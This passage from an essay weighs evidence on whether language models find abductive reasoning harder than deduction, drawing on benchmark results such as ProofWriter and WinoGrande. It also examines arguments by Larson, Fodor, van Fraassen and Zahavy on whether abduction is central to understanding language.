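Some of the official answers are also doubtful. One claim is that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence is that the university is in Beijing. All the models answered "supports", but the official answer is "refutes", even though China is such a state. Another pair is classed as deductive, but its claim that a town was "like warzone" doesn't strictly follow from its evidence, a lockdown of schools and an appeal to stay indoors. The annotators also disagreed most often about the climate pairs, which make up most of the abductive ones. Their agreement on the climate pairs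 was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In practice, "deductive" in RECV means roughly that the evidence states the answer, and "abductive" means that it leaves a gap. The results are decent evidence that these models did worse when they were given incomplete evidence. People might well do worse in that case too.

### Finding the missing fact

Formal problems avoid most disputes about the right answer. ProofWriter, a 2021 dataset of small theories written in English, can be used to test both deduction and abduction with the same rules. A model can try to prove a conclusion that follows from the facts and rules. To test abduction, someone can remove a fact that every proof needs and ask the model which fact would make the conclusion provable again. "Abduction" here means finding a formal premise, which need not be plausible.

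In their survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi and colleagues gave missing-fact questions from three datasets to eleven models: five versions of Qwen, three of Llama, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. In ProofWriter, the model must list every fact that would by itself make the conclusion provable, while in AbductionRules and NeuLR it must give one fact. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for four of the models.

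| Model | ProofWriter | AbductionRules | NeuLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5 | 99.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 95.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2 | 92.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on one test of formal abduction and wrong on nearly four fifths of another. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. In the lawn theory, for example, either rain or the sprinkler would be a sufficient explanation, but a model that names only rain gets no credit under ProofWriter's exact scoring.

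Salimi and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit by combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that names only rain has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 67%. GPT-5.4's F1 on ProofWriter was 61.6%, almost three times its exact score.

A deductive question usually has one right answer, because the conclusion either follows or it doesn't. The proper deductive counterpart to ProofWriter's missing-fact task would be to list every conclusion that follows from a theory, which is much harder than judging one conclusion. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) describes the same imbalance in a system that writes inferences in English. Its deductive steps typically have a clear logical form, while an abductive step can have several valid results, some more specific than others. The system therefore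 checks whether its deductive component can get from each proposed premise back to the original conclusion. Researchers could score abductive answers similarly and accept any premise that works.

Salimi and colleagues didn't ask the models to prove conclusions from the same theories, so we can't tell from their scores whether deduction would have been easier. The scores also show that tests of "abduction" can differ greatly, since the same GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% on ART, where abduction means choosing a plausible everyday cause.

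### Adding the studies together

The survey also pools published results from three studies that tested models on more than one kind of reasoning: RECV, *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), and a study by Sheng and colleagues (2025), whose UniADILR dataset covers abductive, deductive and inductive logic. Each data point is one model's accuracy on one dataset with one method, such as plain prompts, written reasoning or further training.

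Median accuracy was 80.0% on deduction, 42.5% on abduction and 28.8% on induction. Salimi and colleagues also paired deductive and abductive results from the same model and method. In most pairs, the deductive score was high and the abductive score was below 50%.

The choice of datasets could easily produce the 37-point difference between the medians, so that difference should not be read as the extra difficulty of abduction. GPT-5.4's scores on two abductive datasets differ by 78 points. Chance levels also vary, because guessing raises scores on a test with two options, as in RECV, but hardly at all on one where the model has to write the answer.

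Something like this seems to have happened, judging by RECV's numbers. Of the 45 abductive accuracies that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report, 43 are above the pooled median of 42.5%. If the survey included them all, the low median must come mainly from the other two studies.

Deductive and abductive problems can also differ in how many steps they take. Xu and colleagues use invented names so that knowledge of the world can't help. In their sample deductive problem, the model is told that a creature belongs to a certain kind and that this kind is afraid of another, and has to say what the creature is afraid of. That takes one step. Their sample abductive problem takes several, each building on the last. A model could do worse on longer problems simply because it has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will get through four steps without a mistake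 only about 66% of the time.

A different choice of datasets has produced the opposite ranking. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) tested language models on 24 datasets covering deduction, abduction and induction, and found that they did best on abduction. Salimi and colleagues advise caution about their own comparison, because few experiments have tested the same models on different kinds of reasoning under the same conditions.

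Another limitation is the age of the models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were weak at deduction, but leading systems in 2026 produce mathematical proofs that software can check line by line. Those proofs don't show that deduction is now easier than abduction, because proving a theorem often requires first thinking of a useful intermediate statement, which Salimi and colleagues count as a creative form of abduction.

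### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The syllogism test comes closest to a fair comparison, because it uses the same sentences and nearly the same options for both tasks. A better version would start from a chain of rules, such as "rain wets the lawn" and "a wet lawn makes the path muddy". For deduction, the model would be told that it rained and choose which of four statements follows. For abduction, it would be told that the path is muddy and choose which of four facts, added to the rules, would imply this. Both questions would need the same two rules, and a solver could confirm that each has exactly one right option.

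"None of these" and negated statements should be correct equally often in both tasks, so that a habit of choosing or avoiding them affects both scores equally. The models should also be allowed the same amount of written reasoning in each task. Half of the items could use invented words and half everyday ones, to separate finding a formal premise from judging what is plausible. Testing people on the same items would be useful too, since nobody yet knows whether they would find the abductive ones easier, as Abe and colleagues expect.

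However, a list of four options removes most of the search through possible hypotheses, which, according to the complexity results, is much of what makes abduction hard. The experiment therefore needs a second version in which the model writes its own answers to the same questions and a solver accepts any answer that works, unless it merely restates what the question supplied. If removing the options lowered accuracy much more on the abductive questions than on the deductive ones, that would be good evidence that coming up with explanations is harder for models than drawing conclusions.

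## Whether abduction is the core of language understanding

Even a perfectly fair comparison of scores would leave open whether abduction is the core of language understanding, because that claim can mean three different things:

- **Task:** a good interpretation of a text is in effect the best available explanation of it, however the reader arrived at it.
- **Process:** readers, or programs that understand language, arrive at it by producing candidate explanations and comparing them.
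- **Theory:** nobody can build a machine that understands language without first having an explicit theory of abduction.

Any of these claims can be true without the next. One calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a stored table. They perform the same task by different processes, and someone could copy out the table without knowing any theory of arithmetic. Hobbs's worked examples mainly support the claim about the task. The experiments on human reading count against the claim about the process, at least in its weighted-abduction form. The claim about theory is the boldest, and its best-known defender is Erik Larson.

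### Larson's argument

Larson is a computer scientist who worked at Cyc's parent company in the early 2000s and later founded two AI companies. A review from the Independent Institute reduces his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to three steps:

1. Human-level intelligence needs abduction.
2. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
3. So computers do not have human-level intelligence.

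Larson is mainly concerned with language, where he calls abduction "central and irreplaceable" in passages quoted in The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021). He argues that deduction can't replace it because people can't write down most of what they know as rules. Learning from data, which he classes as induction, can't replace it either, because people often draw conclusions that no past data contain. He adds that combining the two won't help, since the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct".

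That last point doesn't follow. Multiplication is a different operation from addition, but a calculator can multiply by adding. Similarly, a program can deduce what each hypothesis implies, weigh the hypotheses by learned frequencies, and return "the sprinkler" as its explanation of the wet lawn.

Larson knows of such programs but doesn't think they perform abduction. He calls abductive logic programming a version of deduction, and describes Bayesian networks as "variants of induction". A network may get its probabilities by induction, from counts of how often things happen. But it then uses them to infer a particular cause from a wet lawn, which is abduction in Peirce's sense. If learning from experience made an inference inductive, nearly every human guess would be inductive too. A stronger objection would be that neither kind of program can produce a hypothesis that its rules or variables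 leave out.

The three steps also depend on the premise that a computer can do only what somebody knows how to program. Learning systems make this doubtful. Nobody can write out rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, yet programs trained on photographs recognise cats. Nature also produced general intelligence without a theory of abduction, and Larson himself, in FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, cites its existence in nature as the reason machines with general intelligence aren't impossible.

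### The sentences that computers were supposed to fail

Larson's test cases include sentences like Winograd's about the police and the women. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists the conditions that Hector Levesque and colleagues set for these pairs in 2012. People should find them easy, and knowing what kinds of thing a word can describe, or which words often occur together, shouldn't be enough to solve them. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, because pills can't be pregnant.

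Mind Matters (2021) reports a talk in which Larson used a similar sentence. In the sentence, a speaker admits to an audience that computers are impressive, but warns that "they" will regret having bought a current model. "They" are clearly the audience. If the speaker warns instead that "they" will never achieve artificial intelligence, "they" are the computers. According to the article, computers have "an incredibly hard time" working out what such pronouns refer to.

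This was already out of date. *WinoWhat* reports that language models had reportedly passed 90% on Levesque's challenge by 2019. That score somewhat overstated the models' ability, since word associations gave away some of the answers. Other researchers found in 2020 that changing a tense, a gender or a synonym could change the models' answers.

WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar items, was harder. People get about 94% of it right, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. *WinoWhat* reworded part of WinoGrande, and every model tested did worse on the new wording. This suggests that the models relied partly on phrasing, although rewording can also make a sentence less natural. Those models are now old, and a mid-range model of 2026 scored 94%, about the same as people, on ART, which tests everyday explanations instead of pronouns.

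Larson has largely conceded that language models can answer hard language questions. Horgan (2023), in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, summarises Larson's talk about ChatGPT, which had solved language problems that Larson's book predicted would remain unsolved for some time. In *After AI* (2026), Larson writes that Anthropic took his book as training data and that its model then "impressively" answered the hard language questions in it. The model may have seen the answers in the book, so this is weak evidence by itself.

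His prediction to FARSIGHT that a language model would not grasp the difference between "me riding a horse" and "a horse riding me" is easier to judge. A system with that weakness could hardly write long mathematical proofs that software verifies line by line, because reversing a relation usually ruins a proof.

### An ability without a theory

Suppose models can now interpret the sentences Larson thought they would fail on. If they use abduction to do it, then learning from data has produced abduction without anyone having a theory of it. If they don't, then understanding language doesn't require abduction, and the first step of his argument is false.

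Larson could reply that the models give the right answers without understanding anything. He could then keep his argument, but he could no longer use it to predict anything that a model can't do. The reply also fits badly with his own standard, since he told FARSIGHT that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that an AI was intelligent.

So Larson's reasoning has failed, at least for language, as well as his forecast of how long progress would take. He reasoned that current methods would not get there because nobody had an adequate theory of abduction. That inference failed, even though the premise may well still be true.

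Larson now says that the success of language models has taught us nothing interesting about how people solve problems or where their intelligence comes from. He is criticizing the science rather than predicting what machines will do, and the criticism has some merit. McDermott had a similar regret when he gave up trying to state, independently of any program, what people know.

A theory would also help predict a system's mistakes. In the 2023 talk, Larson objected that nobody could say in advance which questions ChatGPT would get wrong. It correctly inferred that a woman shot her co-workers because she had lost her job, but it also tended to invent causal links between unrelated events. Ng and Mooney's coherence measure can lead to the same mistake, as with the man who supposedly moved to California because he was 22, but Norvig and Wilensky could trace that mistake to the formula and predict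 other texts that would trigger it.

### Everything a reader believes

Fodor had a deeper reason for doubting that computers could perform abduction. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he accepted that a self-contained part of the mind might work out a sentence's grammar and something like its logical form. He thought judging explanations was different, for two reasons.

Any belief may turn out to be relevant to an inference. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, published in The New Atlantis, illustrates this with a coffee mug. Its owner knows countless things about it, including that it would break if it fell from the window and that it played no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows through the room, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold down paper.

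The other reason is that the quality of an explanation depends on everything else the person believes. Explaining a wet lawn by a burst pipe requires most people to assume something new, but it requires hardly any new assumption from someone who has just seen the water company digging up the road.

Fodor understood computation as responding only to the form of the statements it works on. "A pipe burst" has the same form for both observers, so its form can't show whether the explanation is simple or extravagant. A program could treat all its beliefs as one enormous statement, but Fodor thought checking all of it every time would be hopelessly impractical.

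One reply is that people rarely consult everything they believe, so a machine doesn't have to do so to understand language as well as they do. Sperber and Wilson hold that hearers use what comes to mind easily, and most of the people who checked the text about spray cans missed a contradiction within it.

A second reply is that small local steps can produce a result that depends on everything. Someone adding a million numbers handles only two at a time, but changing any one of them changes the total. In a language model, the attention mechanism relates words across a whole passage, and a large share of what the model has learned can affect each word it produces. This happens quickly enough to be useful, so Fodor's worry about practicality looks much weaker than it did.

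Neither reply shows that models weigh each piece of evidence correctly. In the cyberattack test, models received new evidence at every turn but usually kept their first answer.

### The interpretation nobody thought of

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen argued that the best available explanation deserves belief only if the true one is likely to be among those available. Comparing the candidates with one another can't establish that, because they may all be false.

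This happens to readers and listeners too. A child hears the hymn line "Gladly the cross I'd bear" and decides it is about a cross-eyed bear named Gladly. That interpretation accounts for every sound. The child never considers the right one because nobody the child knows would put "the cross" before "I'd bear".

Suppose a reader thinks of the right interpretation 80% of the time and, having thought of it, chooses it 95% of the time. The reader will be right 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95). Choosing the right interpretation every time they think of it would raise this to only 80%.

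Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem. If the child gives the bear a probability of 90% and some other reading 10%, the child is assuming that one of the two is right. The child could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but would then have to estimate how likely that unknown thing was to produce these words.

Van Fraassen considered and rejected the reply that people have, as Peirce believed, a natural talent for thinking of true hypotheses. The reply is much more convincing for language than for science, because speakers choose words to bring the right interpretation to mind, while planets don't move in ways meant to help astronomers. The reply fails when a speaker misjudges the audience, or when a text reaches an audience its writer never imagined, such as modern readers of an old text.

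ART's choosing task always includes the official answer, so a high score on it gives no evidence about how a model would handle a bad lot, where every candidate is wrong. A model that writes its own explanations can at least add candidates. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi and colleagues recommend using models to generate hypotheses and having people check them. They describe a study in which investigators found some of a model's hypotheses about a crime new and worth pursuing, even if they turned out to be wrong.

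### Predicting text by inferring what lies behind it

Language models begin by learning to predict text, which may seem to have little to do with explaining it. But good prediction can depend on working out why a text is the way it is. Take a list that begins "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Australia:". The writer might be listing capitals or largest cities, and both rules fit so far. If *c* stands for the hidden rule, the probability of the next word is

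P(next word | text) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(next word | c, text) × P(c | text)

where Σ means adding up the results for every possible rule. Suppose 70% of such lists give capitals and 30% give largest cities. The next word is then "Canberra" with a probability of 70% and "Sydney" with a probability of 30%. If the list had also included "Turkey: Ankara", the rule would almost certainly be capitals, because Istanbul is larger, and the prediction would be "Canberra". A good predictor has to behave as if it had reasoned from the list to the writer's rule.

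Sang Michael Xie and colleagues developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without further training. They considered artificial text in which a hidden "concept" shapes each document. They proved that an ideal predictor of such text would infer the concept the examples share, and that its predictions would approach the best possible as the number of examples grew. Small networks trained on such text also learned from examples, but not when all the training text came from a single concept.

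Later tests suggest that the theory is at best an approximation for real language models. Suppose a model is given the results of ten coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.6. If it then generates more tosses itself, its prediction should still average 0.6, because the generated tosses are not evidence about the coin. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes showed in 2024 that language models violate this requirement, so they are not exact Bayesian reasoners.

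In 2025, Sohaib Imran, Rob Lamb and Peter Atkinson tested inference to a hidden cause more directly. They trained GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of how they behave, but on no examples of their conversations. GPT-4o could correctly name at least one of the chatbots when shown replies typical of it. Because no training text had paired the replies with the name, GPT-4o had to connect the replies with a description and the description with a name. The result is modest, but it is better evidence of inference than naming fire as the cause of smoke.

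Whether this counts as abduction depends partly on the definition of abduction. An ideal Bayesian predictor assigns probabilities, such as 70% to "Canberra" and 30% to "Sydney", and never settles on an explanation. Floridi and colleagues report that some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as Bayesian reasoning described in words. Others, notably Igor Douven, think that a good explanation deserves more credence than Bayes' rule gives it.

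### When everything counts as abduction

If every prediction that depends on a hidden cause is abduction, the claim that abduction is the core of language understanding excludes very little. Even a smoke alarm would be performing abduction, since it detects smoke to warn of fire.

Larson's use of the word is similarly broad. According to The New Atlantis, he applies it to Copernicus's placing the sun at the centre of the solar system, to Poe's detective concluding that an orangutan committed two murders, and even to recognising an azalea. The Independent Institute's review complains that abduction becomes a "catch-all" for human intelligence. The complaint seems fair, because something all these achievements share can't distinguish understanding a sentence from recognising a flower.

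The claim about the task can also become empty if researchers adjust the costs in weighted abduction after seeing which interpretation people prefer, so that this interpretation has the lowest cost. The claim rules out possible findings only if researchers fix the costs in advance.

If abduction is defined as a process, one sensible requirement is that a system should become less confident in an explanation when it learns of a rival that accounts for the same evidence. For example, someone who blames the sprinkler for a wet lawn should become less sure on learning that the street is wet too, which suggests rain. A smoke alarm fails this test because it keeps sounding even when the smoke is clearly from burnt toast. Under this stricter definition, much ordinary reading might not count as abduction.

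The opposite view can be just as hard to test. When a model outperforms people on a reasoning task, Floridi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the pattern from similar examples. They also say that if future models include an "abduction engine", this will only confirm that current ones lack abduction. Given both replies, it is hard to think of a result that would count against their view, though Sun and Saparov's results with invented animals should, at least somewhat.

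One of their claims is easier to test. They say models are prone to "over-abduction", offering an explanation when a person would say more information is needed. But Norvig and Wilensky found much the same fault in programs that choose the lowest-cost explanation, and those programs certainly perform abduction. Over-abduction would therefore be evidence that models perform abduction badly rather than not at all.

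### When everything counts as deduction

Silva (2023), in *Coherence of Inferences*, instead removes the distinction by arguing that every inference is deductive. Logic textbooks present "if A then B; A; therefore B" as a way of reaching a conclusion. Silva treats it as a requirement for coherence, which someone violates by accepting the premises and denying the conclusion. On this account, people reach their conclusions by intuition, and a coherent reasoner treats the premises as sufficient for the conclusion.

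On this account, someone who concludes from a wet lawn that it rained must think that, in the circumstances, a wet lawn is enough to establish rain. If the sprinkler turns out to be responsible, the person gives up the belief that the wet lawn was enough. This changes the premises, but it is still true in the logic that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

This works less well for people who are unsure. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the sprinkler was on was 64%, and someone who accepts that figure doesn't think the evidence establishes that it was on. Silva could say that the conclusion is only "the sprinkler was probably on". That might be a valid deduction from premises about probability, but the person would still need a reason to choose those premises. Logicians met the same difficulty when they turned default reasoning into deduction by adding premises. Silva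 calls the source of the premises "intuition" but doesn't describe how it works.

### Einstein's jump

Silva cites Einstein in support, because Einstein insisted that logical thinking is necessarily deductive. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein to argue that deduction isn't enough. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. It shows a "jump" from experience to a set of axioms, then the deduction of statements that can be tested against experience. The two uses of Einstein are compatible, because he placed the jump outside logic.

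Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump. The case study is general relativity, which Einstein began working on in 1907. At the time, Newton's theory of gravity had hardly any known errors. The main one was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing to learn from.

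Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist released would seem to fall, all at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that within such a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but couldn't have come up with the assumptions. To remedy this, Zahavy proposes connecting models to simulated physical worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

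The argument is convincing on why reducing prediction errors might not lead to a new theory, but less convincing on why the missing ingredient should be physical experience. One case can show how Einstein found the idea, but not that there was no other way to find it. The puzzle was also available in print, since text can describe an unexplained coincidence. Physicists had measured two kinds of mass, one governing resistance to acceleration and the other the pull of gravity, and found them equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory used this equality without explaining it.

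A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and ask it to explain why the two masses are equal. Elenchos, the test of changed rules by Steiglechner and colleagues, does something related on a much smaller scale.

Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the jump would need a different kind of simulation. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. Solving such problems often takes new ideas as well as long deductions, so it would be risky to assume that AI systems can't make jumps in any subject.

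Understanding a sentence seldom requires anything like Einstein's jump. Einstein needed a premise that nobody had proposed, whereas a reader of "The plane taxied to the terminal" has to choose among familiar meanings. A model that could not invent general relativity could still understand a newspaper. New metaphors and words used in unfamiliar senses are closer to Einstein's case, because the reader has to construct a meaning instead of choosing one. They would test the limits of what a model can interpret better than physics would.
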